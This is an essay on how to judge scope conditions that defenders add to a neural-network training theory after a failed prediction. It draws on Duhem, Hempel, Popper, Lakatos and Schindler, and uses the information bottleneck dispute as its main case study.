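# Judging a theory of neural network training that gains new conditions after a failed prediction

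## Failed predictions, hidden assumptions and scope conditions

A theory of training dynamics is a general claim about how and why a neural network changes as it learns. Researchers test such a theory by working out what it implies about a training run and checking whether that happens. When a prediction fails, the theory's defenders sometimes reply that the theory was meant to apply only in certain circumstances, which nobody had written down. A statement of those circumstances is called a scope condition. It is post hoc if people propose it only after they know the result it is meant to explain. Some post hoc conditions have been real discoveries about where a mechanism operates, while others have protected a theory by excluding any result that could count against it. Philosophers of science have discussed this difference for more than a century, mostly using examples from physics.

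In an invented example, the theory is that weight decay (a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step) causes delayed generalisation, in which a network does well on unseen data only long after it has fitted its training data. If so, a network trained without weight decay should not generalise late. A laboratory trains one, and it fits its training examples perfectly by step 1,000. On unseen examples it does no better than guessing until about step 40,000, and then it gets nearly all of them right. The theory's defender replies that the laboratory used a recurrent network, an older design, and that the theory covers only transformers, the design behind most current language models. These facts alone do not show whether the defender has learned something about the theory's scope or is just avoiding the failed prediction.

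### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training is a search for good values of those numbers. The loss is a single figure for how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples, and the gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient step moves every weight a small way in the opposite direction. With w for the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, the plainest version is:

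new w = w − η × (gradient of L at w)

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into steps, such as the line above. Adam, a common alternative, rescales each weight's step using a running record of past gradients. The random seed is the number from which the computer generates a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed usually end with different weights.

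Weight decay adds one factor to the rule, with λ for its strength:

new w = (1 − ηλ) × w − η × (gradient of L at w)

If η is 0.001 and λ is 1, each step multiplies every weight by 0.999 before applying the gradient update. A weight with zero gradient would shrink to about 37 per cent of its original size in 1,000 steps. The usual measure of the overall size of the weights is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of their squares.

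Training accuracy is the share of training examples the network gets right, and test accuracy is the share it gets right among examples held back from training. Researchers call it grokking when test accuracy climbs long after training accuracy has reached its maximum, as in the invented case.

### Duhem's problem

The classic account of why a failed prediction settles less than it seems to comes from the French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, written in the early twentieth century. Call the theory T and the expected observation O. T by itself does not yield O. To get from one to the other, a researcher also needs auxiliary hypotheses, assumptions about the equipment, the set-up and the rest of the world. Call them A₁ to Aₙ. The prediction then has this form:

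(T and A₁ and … and Aₙ) implies O

If O does not appear, at least one item in the bracket is false. Logic alone does not determine which, so choosing an item to give up requires other grounds.

Duhem's own example was a test of Franz Neumann's proposal that polarised light vibrates parallel to what physicists call the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener arranged two beams so that light and dark bands should appear if Neumann was right. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed, among much else, that brightness depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that if brightness depends on the average potential energy instead, Wiener's result is consistent with Neumann's proposal.

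Duhem thought the difficulty was limited to physics and similar sciences. Later philosophers have mostly extended it to every field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, and it applies to the invented case. The theory may be false. The measurement may also be wrong. For example, training examples that leaked into the test set would make the test accuracy meaningless. There may be a problem with the implementation. In PyTorch, a widely used programming library, the optimiser AdamW applies a weight decay of 0.01 by default, so leaving weight decay unspecified does not turn it off. Or the theory may be true of transformers, and the mistake was expecting it to hold for a recurrent network. The result may also be due to chance, since another seed might have given a different one.

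King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey of machines that carry out research, argues that after a failed experiment such a machine should determine whether the hypothesis is wrong or whether the procedure, reagent, instrument or analysis was at fault. It should also propose further experiments to find out.

Duhem's view of how hard it is to find the faulty assumption behind a failed prediction seems too pessimistic for some modern work. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who must diagnose a patient from symptoms of the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel. *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018), a study of the discovery of the Higgs boson, reports that particle physicists had tested each of their auxiliary hypotheses under several conditions, some of them before the collider existed. A researcher who trains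 small networks is arguably even better placed, because they can rerun the same code, change one setting and read every weight at every step.

Testing one setting at a time is difficult because the largest models cost too much to retrain for a comparison, and because settings interact. In the formula for weight decay, for example, the shrinkage at each step is the learning rate η times the coefficient λ, so a researcher who halves only the learning rate also halves the shrinkage.

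### What a scope condition does to a theory

The defender in the invented case keeps the auxiliary hypotheses and revises the theory from "T" to "if C, then T", where C is "the network is a transformer".

Adding the condition makes the theory safer by reducing its empirical content, the set of possible observations that it rules out. The original theory ruled out late generalisation without weight decay in any network. The amended theory rules it out only in transformers, and is therefore compatible with a recurrent network generalising late, early or never. In general, a theory T implies "if C, then T", where C is the added condition, but "if C, then T" does not imply T. The amended theory can therefore never rule out anything that the original allowed.

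How much content the theory loses depends on the added condition C. If C excludes only one rare design, the theory loses little. But suppose C is "nothing interferes with the effect of weight decay", and the only way to find out whether something interfered is to check whether the prediction came true. Then no observation could conflict with the theory.

Changing an auxiliary hypothesis need not narrow a theory's scope. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and dropped the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846. Newton's law still applied to every body in the sky, including Uranus. If astronomers had instead concluded that gravitation works differently that far from the sun, they would have added a scope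 condition, and the law would have covered less than before.

### Why lateness alone does not condemn a condition

No theory could meet the standard that a condition counts only if somebody stated it before the result came in. The philosopher Hempel explained why in *Provisoes* (1988). If a bar magnet is broken in two and the halves are hung close together on long threads, then by the theory of magnetism they should swing into a straight line. But they won't if there is a strong magnetic field nearby or a draught, and if the bar was hot when it broke, the pieces may not be magnets at all. The theory contains no list of such disturbances, and it could hardly contain a complete one, because many of them, such as draughts, have nothing to do with magnetism.

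Hempel called these unstated assumptions provisos and gave them a place in the logic. With S₁ for a description of the starting situation and S₂ for the predicted outcome, every application of a theory T has the form:

(P and S₁ and T) implies S₂

Here P is the proviso that S₁ leaves out nothing that would affect the outcome. Unlike a scope condition, which is part of the theory, P concerns only one application of it. But the two are closely related, because a disturbance that keeps occurring in one kind of case is a natural reason to add a scope condition excluding such cases.

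Hempel took this to be a stronger point than Duhem's. Duhem held that a large enough group of hypotheses does imply an observation, but Hempel argued that even the whole group does not, because we must always assume as well that nothing else affected the outcome. *The Duhem-Quine thesis and the dark matter problem* (2015) raises a similar worry, that working physicists can never be sure they have accounted for every auxiliary assumption.

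Some conditions will come to light only when a prediction fails, and the history of science has plenty of respectable examples. The philosopher Imre Lakatos objected that simple versions of falsificationism, the view that scientists should drop a theory once a prediction fails, make too much of that history look irrational. By that standard, too many scientists would have been clinging to hypotheses they should have recognised as refuted, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) puts it.

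Timing is also a poor guide to which repairs work. When Mercury too strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers tried the repair that had worked for Uranus and proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Both repairs came after a failed prediction, and both were sensible at the time. Astronomers could test them by looking for the planets. They found Neptune but not Vulcan, which does not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

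Robert Millikan measured the electric charge on tiny drops of oil and argued that every charge was a whole multiple of one smallest charge. Felix Ehrenhaft ran similar experiments and found smaller charges. Millikan suggested that dust had settled on Ehrenhaft's drops, that the drops had partly evaporated, or that the batteries were running down. Ehrenhaft took great care to exclude such disturbances and still got deviant results. Nobody ever fully traced the cause or properly confirmed Millikan's explanations, which he had offered only after the conflicting results appeared. According to Hempel, Millikan prevailed because Ehrenhaft's results turned out not to be generally reproducible, while Millikan's ideas held up in quite different applications.

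Hempel held that scientists who routinely blame failed predictions on some unspecified disturbance leave their theory unable to predict or explain anything. In ordinary periods of research, he thought, scientists look only for the kinds of disturbance that are already relevant according to some accepted theory. This restraint is harder to exercise in the study of neural networks, which has much less accepted theory.

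### Why the problem is common in research on neural networks

A training run has dozens of settings that might matter, including the network's design and size, the data, the optimiser, the learning rate and how it changes over time, the initial scale of the weights, and the seed. Suppose that eight settings were the same in every run where a theory's predictions held, and that all eight were different in the run where its prediction failed. Someone defending the theory can blame any one of the eight changes or any combination of them. That gives 255 possible scope conditions, all of which fit the results so far.

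The smaller settings can also affect results. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) collect examples in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. Even high-level results can change with the seed, and a behaviour found in one model may be missing from another trained on slightly different data. Sparse autoencoders, which pick out the features a network represents internally, can learn different features when they start from different random values.

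Hidden conditions also come from how theorists derive their results. Real networks are usually too complicated to solve on paper, so theorists solve simpler ones. They may assume infinitely wide layers, or steps so small that training becomes a smooth flow. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, 2026) counts such "solvable idealized settings" among the main strands of work from which a theory is emerging, and says they are valuable because they give intuition about realistic systems. But a result derived this way has the form "if C, then T" from the start. People tend to leave out C when they repeat the result, so a defender who adds it after a failure may only be putting it back.

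*Various Thoughts and Links*, a post on the political scientist John Patty's blog, reserves the term "scope condition" for limits that follow from a theory, and treats limits read off the data as mere "selection criteria". Most people use the term more loosely, but the distinction is useful. A defender who can point to the line of the derivation where the assumption enters is in a better position than one who has to invent a condition, because the reason for the condition does not depend on the failed run. The defence is weaker if the same person had earlier welcomed favourable results from networks that broke the assumption just as badly.

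Biderman and colleagues observe that researchers in this field describe in great detail how a model behaves after training but rarely predict it beforehand. This is an expert judgement, which they don't support with a count of papers. They name one clear exception, scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data or computing budget. Laboratories use these formulas to forecast the final loss of a run with reasonable accuracy, and they plan runs around the forecasts. If a run departs from its forecast early on, that is a sign that something is wrong.

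Their other good example began with a failed prediction. Researchers working with Pythia, a family of language models built for studying training, predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text that appeared late in training. The first experiments suggested that order made no difference. Later researchers kept the hypothesis and refined the method, and two studies then found the predicted effect. Biderman, who also led the Pythia work, and colleagues present this as science going as it should. It could equally describe people adjusting their methods until they get the answer they want, but the hypothesis was on record before the first experiment and the finding held across models, and both facts count against that reading. Most theories of training have no such record, so when one fails, its critics and defenders have to reconstruct what it predicted when they already know the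 result.

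## Establishing what was predicted and whether it failed

To judge a condition that defenders added after a failure, one has to know what the theory predicted without it. This is often less clear than people remember. Later papers repeat a theory in simplified form, and once a result is out, critics tend to recall a bolder prediction than defenders do. It helps to work through the documents in date order:

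1. Find the earliest dated statement of the theory, and use the first version if its authors revised it.
2. List the assumptions in the derivation and, separately, the settings of the experiments.
3. Write down the prediction that a neutral reader would have drawn: which quantity should change, in which direction, in which networks and why. The best person to do this is someone who hasn't seen the later result.
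4. Check that the later test measured the quantity the theory is about.
5. Check that other researchers can reproduce both the original finding and the failure.

The last two steps come before any verdict on the theory because the fault may lie in an auxiliary hypothesis, such as the assumption that the measurement was sound. This is known as Duhem's problem.

### Stated, implied and new conditions

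Once the prediction is written down, a judge can check whether it already included the defenders' condition. Sometimes it did, and the critics ignored it. The evidence is a sentence, written before the critics' test, from which a reader could have known not to expect the effect in the case they tested. If such a sentence exists, the prediction didn't fail. A general caution that the effect may not hold everywhere is not enough, because it doesn't identify any case in advance.

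Sometimes the original derivation depends on the new condition even though nobody wrote it down. To show this, a defender has to point to a step in that derivation that doesn't follow without the condition. A derivation rewritten after the failure is much weaker evidence, because its author already knew which condition the theory needed.

A condition is new if it appears in neither the original text nor the derivation. New conditions often began as experimental settings. If the original researchers used one optimiser throughout, that doesn't show they thought the effect depended on it, though a defender can later say that the theory was always about that optimiser. A new condition may still turn out to be true, but the original work doesn't count as evidence for it, so it needs evidence of its own.

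### What the information bottleneck theory predicted

The information bottleneck theory of deep learning is a useful case because researchers have disagreed about its measurements, its mechanism and its scope. The theory treats a network as a series of steps, each of which passes on some of the information in the input. Write X for the input, Y for the correct label and T for the activity of a hidden layer, one of the layers between input and output. The mutual information between X and T is the number of bits by which knowing T reduces uncertainty about X:

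I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

H(X), the entropy of X, measures the uncertainty about the input, and H(X|T) measures the uncertainty that remains after observing T. According to the theory, a good layer has a high I(T;Y), which makes it useful for predicting the label, and an I(X;T) no higher than it needs for that prediction.

Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied this idea to neural networks in 2015. *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) tracked both quantities during training and reported two phases. For the first few hundred epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the layers gained information about the labels. Over the next thousands of epochs, they lost information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second phase compression and believed it was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting,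 where a network does well on its training examples but badly on new ones.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also proposed a cause for the fall in I(X;T). Stochastic gradient descent calculates each step from a small random batch of examples, so the gradient is noisy. Once the training error is small, the average gradient shrinks below the noise and the weights drift more or less at random. They argued that this drift makes H(X|T) as large as it can be without raising the training error. Since H(X) is fixed, I(X;T) has to fall.

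The main experiments used small networks with up to seven layers and between two and 12 neurons per layer. Each hidden neuron turned its summed input into an output using the activation function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The task was to learn an artificial yes-or-no rule over 4,096 possible inputs. To estimate the information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin its output fell into.

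Later summaries sometimes get these settings wrong. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), a study of language-model training as compression, describes the 2017 networks as trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby used MNIST only to examine the noise in the gradients, and left measuring information on large problems to later work. Someone judging the theory from this summary would think it had passed a harder test than it had.

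Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby were cautious in places about how widely their claim applied. They wrote that researchers should verify the compression phase on larger problems, and they concluded that compression could explain the success of deep learning if their findings held for general networks. But they also called their settings standard, said they were "convinced that our analysis and observations are general", and expected the transition between phases to become sharper in larger networks.

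A neutral reader in 2017 would probably have summarised the prediction roughly as follows: when a deep network is trained by stochastic gradient descent on enough data, its hidden layers first gain information about the label and then lose information about the input because of gradient noise, and this loss is largely why the network generalises well. This summary does not exclude networks with ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU was already the usual choice in practice.

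### What the critics found

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, first reproduced the original result by running the original code with tanh, and saw both phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the estimated information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, and the networks still did well on test data. Larger networks trained on MNIST showed the same contrast.

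They also studied linear networks, whose neurons pass on their summed input unchanged. These are simple enough that one can calculate the mutual information exactly, assuming a fixed amount of noise in the hidden layer. None of these networks compressed, though some generalised well and others overfitted badly.

To test the proposed cause, Saxe and colleagues trained networks on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the randomness of small batches. The tanh networks still compressed. This result is arguably worse for the theory than the ReLU result, because restricting the theory to tanh networks doesn't avoid it, and a faulty estimator would undermine the original finding just as much. They also argued that although random drift may spread out the weights that different training runs reach, there is no general reason why this should maximise H(X|T), which measures uncertainty about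 inputs within a single trained network.

### The reply, and why the measurement matters

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby first responded by keeping the theory at full scope, rather than limiting it to tanh networks, and rejecting the auxiliary hypothesis that the critics' measurements were sound. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, recount the exchange, which took place on the public review site OpenReview while the critics' paper was under review. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and gave an example of a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two other estimators and still did not find the two phases.

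They had a point about the difficulty of estimation, but it applied to their own results as well. Consider one neuron and 1,000 distinct inputs, all equally likely. The network is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same activation. The mutual information between the input and the bin is then just the entropy of the bins:

I(X;bin) = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of inputs that land in each bin. Suppose that early in training the activations spread evenly over 30 bins. Each p is 1/30, and the estimate is log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. Later the weights have grown and the neuron saturates, so that its outputs crowd up against −1 and 1. If half of the inputs land in each of the two end bins, the estimate is log₂ 2, which is 1 bit.

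In exact arithmetic, tanh never maps two different numbers to the same output, so precise activation values would still distinguish all 1,000 inputs. The true mutual information is log₂ 1,000, about 10 bits, both before and after saturation, despite the apparent loss of almost four bits.

With ReLU, binning can produce a misleading rise in the information estimate. Suppose half of the inputs give an activation of zero and the rest spread evenly over ten other bins, so that the estimate is about 2.7 bits. If the positive activations then grow tenfold while the bins keep their width, they fill 100 bins and the estimate rises to 4.3 bits, even though the neuron distinguishes exactly the same inputs as before. Geiger's (2020) review of the dispute, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reports that ReLU activations tend to grow this way during training.

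Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the difficulty is general. In a deterministic network with a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, the true I(X;T) is infinite if the inputs are continuous. If the inputs come from a finite set, it stays constant for practically any choice of weights. Either way it cannot fall during training, so the movement in the published curves came from the binning. Goldfeld and colleagues found that the curves had tracked clustering. During training, inputs with the same label produced increasingly similar activations, so more of them shared a bin. The 2017 experiments had therefore detected a real change in the network, but not a loss of information.

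Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to every hidden neuron so that the mutual information could change. In tanh networks it then rose and fell in step with the clustering. When they constrained the weights to keep most neurons from saturating, the compression disappeared apart from some small early fluctuations. Test accuracy was 98 per cent with the constraint and 97 per cent without it. Late in training, the test loss rose in the network that compressed but not in the other. They concluded only that compression and generalisation "may not be causally related", which seems appropriately cautious for a comparison of so few networks.

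Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues later proved in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) that controlling the information bottleneck is one way to control generalisation error. It is therefore reasonable to expect compression to help where it happens. The proof does not show that ordinary training compresses, or that compression is why networks generalise.

### Other estimators and an exact measurement

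Studies using other estimators still disagreed. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, adjusted the estimator to the activations during training. Some of their ReLU networks compressed, but the average over 50 random starts had no distinct phases. They also found compression with activation functions that don't saturate at both ends, such as ELU and Swish, so the critics' saturation explanation was also incomplete. Schwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), lists further results with other estimators. In one of them, ReLU networks trained on MNIST compressed only with weight decay, whereas the 2017 paper had reported compression in networks with no explicit regularisation.

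Geiger tabulated 20 studies. Six had found compression, five had not, and nine had mixed results. One of the five was by Schwartz-Ziv himself, with Alexander Alemi, on infinitely wide networks. These counts can't settle whether compression occurs because, as Geiger pointed out, a positive and a negative result conflict only if they come from the same estimator. Different estimators measure different things even when the axes of the graphs carry the same labels. Geiger judged the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one.

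Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks in which each neuron could take only 256 different values, so they could calculate the mutual information exactly by counting instead of estimating it. Over 50 repetitions of the original artificial task, the output layer compressed with both tanh and ReLU activations. The last hidden layer also compressed with tanh, but no hidden layer compressed with ReLU.

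On MNIST, the only ReLU network that showed compression had a layer of just two neurons. The compression was slight, and the network reached an accuracy of about 90 per cent. Networks without such a narrow layer scored above 95 per cent and lost almost no information.

They also repeated the older experiments with different numbers of bins. With 30 bins, the estimates for the ReLU network implied that some layers held more information about the label than the layers before them. That is impossible, since each layer receives only what the previous one passes on. A judge can quickly check an estimator for this error without taking a view on the theory.

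Lorenzen and colleagues accept the objection that this just moves the rounding from the measurement into the network, but they reply that these networks have to learn with the rounded values, so any loss of information really happens. Their networks are still not the ones in the original studies, and they say they did not resolve the controversy over compression. But they did show that estimation errors cannot fully explain why tanh and ReLU networks differ.

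### Where the conditions came from

The improved measurement makes it possible to check which conditions a defender of the theory could find in the 2017 paper.

One condition, that the network needs enough training data, had already been stated. Saxe and colleagues trained a tanh network on 30 per cent of the data and found that it compressed and still overfitted, which they took as evidence against the link between compression and generalisation. But in 2017 Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported that with only 5 per cent of the inputs, compression removed information about the labels, and that this looked very much like overfitting. A defender can fairly say that the counterexample falls under this published limit, although they gave no figure for how much data is enough. The condition does not explain the ReLU and linear networks that generalised without compressing.

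Another candidate condition is noise in the hidden layers. A defender has to infer it from the derivation, which requires that I(X;T) can fall. In a deterministic tanh network it can't, so the argument works only if something blurs the activations. The 2017 paper has a section on "the crucial role of noise", but it mostly concerns noise in the relation between inputs and labels. The derivation therefore implies the condition, but if the defender accepts it, the original experiments no longer support the theory, because their networks had no such noise. Goldfeld and colleagues' noisy ReLU networks satisfy the condition but hardly compressed.

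Restricting the theory to saturating activation functions would add a new condition. The 2017 paper mentions tanh as a setting, but its argument from gradient noise to compression does not use the shape of the activation function. One sentence could be read as already containing the restriction, because it limits the analysis to networks whose sigmoidal (S-shaped) outputs can serve as probabilities. That sentence most naturally refers to the output layer, and the small ReLU networks that Saxe and colleagues tested had sigmoidal output neurons, so they met that condition. The critics first tied compression to saturation, to explain why the original result did not generalise.

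### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers, including *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) and *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), still present the two phases much as they appeared in 2017. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026), by contrast, lists the difficulty of estimation and the doubtful causal link among the unresolved problems, and suggests that the compression phase may be an artefact of particular activation functions.

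Some supporters have changed the theory. *Justices for Information Bottleneck Theory* (2023) added an extra function so that the theory could explain both layers that compress and layers that don't, and presented this as a strength. But the modified theory predicts whether a layer will compress only if the function determines this in advance.

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, tested five activation functions and found compression only with tanh when they used the standard measure. They found it with all five when they used a measure based on synergy, the information that several inputs provide together and none provides alone. The new measure may be a better quantity to study, but it is a different one, so its success does not make the 2017 prediction correct. Westphal and colleagues also still estimate it by binning,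 because the alternatives are too slow to run throughout training.

Others have stopped measuring the disputed quantity. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, note that the results depend heavily on the estimator, so they measure how well a simple decoder can reconstruct a layer's input from its output. Across nine image networks, the effect of training on this score varied with the network's design. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) examines compression in the network's parameters rather than its hidden layers. Simon expects some account of learning as compression to hold up, but thinks researchers still have to explain how a network's design and training produce compression.

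Suppose the defenders had responded in 2018 by limiting the theory to tanh networks. The claim that hidden layers compress would then have agreed with the 30-bin estimates in both the original study and the critics' replication. The proposed cause would still have failed, because tanh networks compressed without gradient noise. Even the agreement on compression would have given the theory little support, because the new condition would have described where a particular estimate falls, and nobody had yet shown that networks lose information where it does. Lorenzen and colleagues concluded that researchers had to solve the estimation problem before they could study the flow of information. Researchers also have to solve it before they can settle the theory's scope, because they can't find out which kinds of network compress if they can't agree on whether a given layer has compressed.

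## What the new condition does to the theory

Once a judge has established that a prediction failed and that the defenders' condition is new, the next step is to compare the theory before and after the change. The amended theory's agreement with the run it originally mispredicted is worth little, because its defenders wrote the condition to produce that agreement. Philosophers call a change ad hoc if it restores agreement with the data and does nothing else for the theory, but they have long disagreed about what else a change should do.

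In the earlier invented example, the theory was that weight decay causes delayed generalisation, but a recurrent network generalised late without it. A defender could reply that the theory covers only transformers, or could appeal to the mechanism. Suppose that, according to the theory, weight decay causes late generalisation by slowly shrinking the weights. The prediction that a network without weight decay won't generalise late then assumes that nothing else is shrinking the weights, and the defender could suggest that something else did in this network. Both replies deal with the failure after the fact, but the second also implies that the network's weight norm fell between step 1,000 and step 40,000, which anyone with saved copies of the weights can check.

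### Popper on testability

Karl Popper thought that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would count against it. But Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, points out that nobody can conclusively disprove a theory, because a defender can always call the results unreliable or say that the conflict is only apparent and will disappear as understanding improves. Logic permits these replies, so he proposed rules of method to limit them. The supreme rule is that the other rules must not protect any scientific statement from falsification. He therefore required that a change to a theory not make it less testable. In later work, he also wanted an explanation to have testable consequences other than the fact it explains.

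The short reply fails both tests because the amended theory rules out less than the original and has no new consequences. The longer reply also narrows the theory but adds the claim about the weight norm.

Taken literally, the ban on reducing testability would exclude every scope condition, including good ones. According to Hooke's law, a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, but only up to a point called the elastic limit. Smid notes in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* that nobody seems to have called this restriction ad hoc, and that bridge designers need to know where the limit lies.

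The new prediction has to follow from the condition or from the reason for it, because one can attach an unrelated fact to any explanation, as Votsis (2016) shows in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within*. For example, the defender could say that the theory covers only transformers and that objects near the Earth's surface fall with an acceleration of about 9.81 metres per second squared. This has more testable content than the restriction alone, and the added part is true, but it defends the theory no better.

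Popper's own example also turned out not to fit his account. Michelson and Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which physicists thought light travelled. Lorentz and FitzGerald saved the ether by proposing that objects contract slightly in the direction of their motion. Einstein called this ad hoc, and Popper said that nobody could test it independently. But the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that it had a separate testable consequence, which the Kennedy-Thorndike experiment had contradicted. Popper conceded the point, as Schindler recounts in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*. Einstein's objection suggests that scientists can object to a repair even when it is testable.

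### Lakatos on research programmes

Imre Lakatos thought it was a mistake to judge one theory at a time. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he distinguishes refuting a theory from rejecting it. Kepler's elliptical orbits may have refuted Descartes's theory that vortices carry the planets round the sun, but only Newton's theory made people give it up.

Lakatos preferred to judge a research programme, a series of theories that share a core of claims while their auxiliary hypotheses change. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something new and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. Lakatos called a change "ad hoc" if it makes no new predictions, if nobody has confirmed its new predictions, or if it does not come out of the programme's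 own strategy for dealing with difficulties.

Unlike the short reply, the longer one makes new predictions, and it comes from the theory's own account of how weight decay works. But nobody has checked the weight norm yet, so none of these predictions has been confirmed. A scope condition alone can never predict anything that the original theory did not, so by Lakatos's standard it always needs an explanation of why the theory fails outside the condition.

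This approach also takes the defender's record into account. Suppose the defender limits the theory to transformers, then to transformers trained with Adam, then to those with fewer than ten layers, each time after another failed prediction. Any one of these conditions might look harmless, but a series of them that leads to no new predictions is a clear case of degeneration.

### Zahar and Worrall on evidence that went into the theory

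Lakatos at first counted a prediction as new only if nobody already knew the result. His colleague Elie Zahar saw that this rule gave the wrong answer for Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known for decades before Einstein that the orbit was odd, yet most people thought that explaining it counted in favour of general relativity. Zahar proposed that a known fact can count as new for a theory if nobody designed the theory to explain it. John Worrall connected this idea to repairs of a theory, arguing that distrust of ad hoc explanations and respect for genuine predictions are "at root the same phenomenon".

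By this standard, the recurrent network's late generalisation supports neither reply, because the defender used it to write both. Recurrent runs that finished years ago could still support the longer reply if the defender had never looked at them before writing it.

Votsis objects that two researchers might reach the same amended theory, one by aiming to explain a result and the other without thinking of it. The theory would then be both ad hoc and not ad hoc. He also accepts an argument by the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour that Einstein did have Mercury in mind. A reasonable answer is that using a result matters because it removes the risk of failure. Someone who adjusts a condition until it fits a run could not have ended up with a condition that conflicts with that run. The researcher who wasn't thinking of the result did take that risk, so the result can help a judge assess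 the theory, even if the final wording is identical.

Results that played no part in building a theory can also be worthless as evidence for it. Some creationists have explained fossils by saying that God wrote them into the rock. As Schindler notes in discussing an argument by the philosopher Eric Barnes, each newly discovered fossil fits this explanation and so might seem to support it independently. The same problem arises if a defender says that whatever a recurrent network does falls outside the theory. More odd results from recurrent networks would fit this claim, but only because no result from a recurrent network could contradict it.

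### Leplin and Schindler on reasons for the change

In 1975 Jarrett Leplin tried to define an ad hoc hypothesis by a long list of conditions, among them that it has no evidence except the result that prompted it, no use outside that experiment and no support from other theory. The short reply meets these three conditions. But Leplin also required the theory to have other problems connected with the failure, so that a satisfactory solution to one would help with the rest. If the recurrent network is the theory's only difficulty, the short reply is not ad hoc by his definition. Schindler and Smid rightly reject this requirement, because a repair can be bad even when the problem is isolated.

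In Schindler's own account, a hypothesis introduced to save a theory is ad hoc if the troublesome data are evidence for it, but neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it. His example is that Mercury and Venus never appear far from the sun in the sky. In Ptolemy's system, which had the Earth at the centre, astronomers had to stipulate that the centres of the smaller circles on which these planets moved stay on the line between the Earth and the sun, though nothing else in the system required this. In Copernicus's system, the two planets orbit inside the Earth's path, so they can never appear far from the sun.

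The short reply is ad hoc by this definition unless someone can explain why recurrent networks should differ from transformers. The longer reply is not ad hoc, because if shrinking weights cause late generalisation, it makes sense to look for them in a network that generalised late.

Schindler argues that independent evidence is neither necessary nor sufficient to clear a hypothesis of being ad hoc. Physicists had complained that the Higgs mechanism, which gives particles their mass, contained arbitrary features, and finding the Higgs boson did not explain those features. Coherence with what people already accept is also an imperfect test, since what they accept may be wrong. Max Planck proposed that energy comes in fixed amounts because this fit measurements of radiation. He had no good theoretical reason for it, and physicists worked for decades to find one. Schindler calls the proposal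 ad hoc but thinks it was justified because nothing better was available. There is little accepted theory about neural networks, so applying Schindler's test to a theory of their training depends heavily on what that theory itself gives reason to expect.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers made the same repair twice, proposing unseen planets to explain the orbits of Uranus and Mercury. Both proposals kept Newton's laws, and those laws would lead one to suspect an extra planet. Both also had consequences beyond the orbit they were meant to explain. Neptune, for example, should disturb the motion of other planets and the sun as well as that of Uranus.

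The Neptune and Vulcan hypotheses would both have passed Popper's and Schindler's tests when astronomers proposed them, but would have failed a strict demand for independent evidence. Schindler, however, finds no sign that astronomers at the time thought the Neptune hypothesis ad hoc. No rule about the form of a repair could have distinguished Neptune, which exists, from Vulcan, which doesn't. Such a rule can exclude a repair that no observation could count against, such as a Vulcan that is undetectable by any means, but the remaining repairs have to be tested by observation.

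The longer reply about the recurrent network is in the same position. If the saved weights show that the norm fell, the defender has a modest success of the kind astronomers had when they explained Uranus's orbit by predicting Neptune. If the norm stayed level or rose, the reply was wrong, though it was a respectable one to make.

### Lakatos's polyhedra

Lakatos had already studied such repairs in mathematics, where their effects are easier to see. His dialogue *Proofs and Refutations*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is about a class discussing a formula for solids with flat faces, or polyhedra. With V for the number of corners, E for edges and F for faces:

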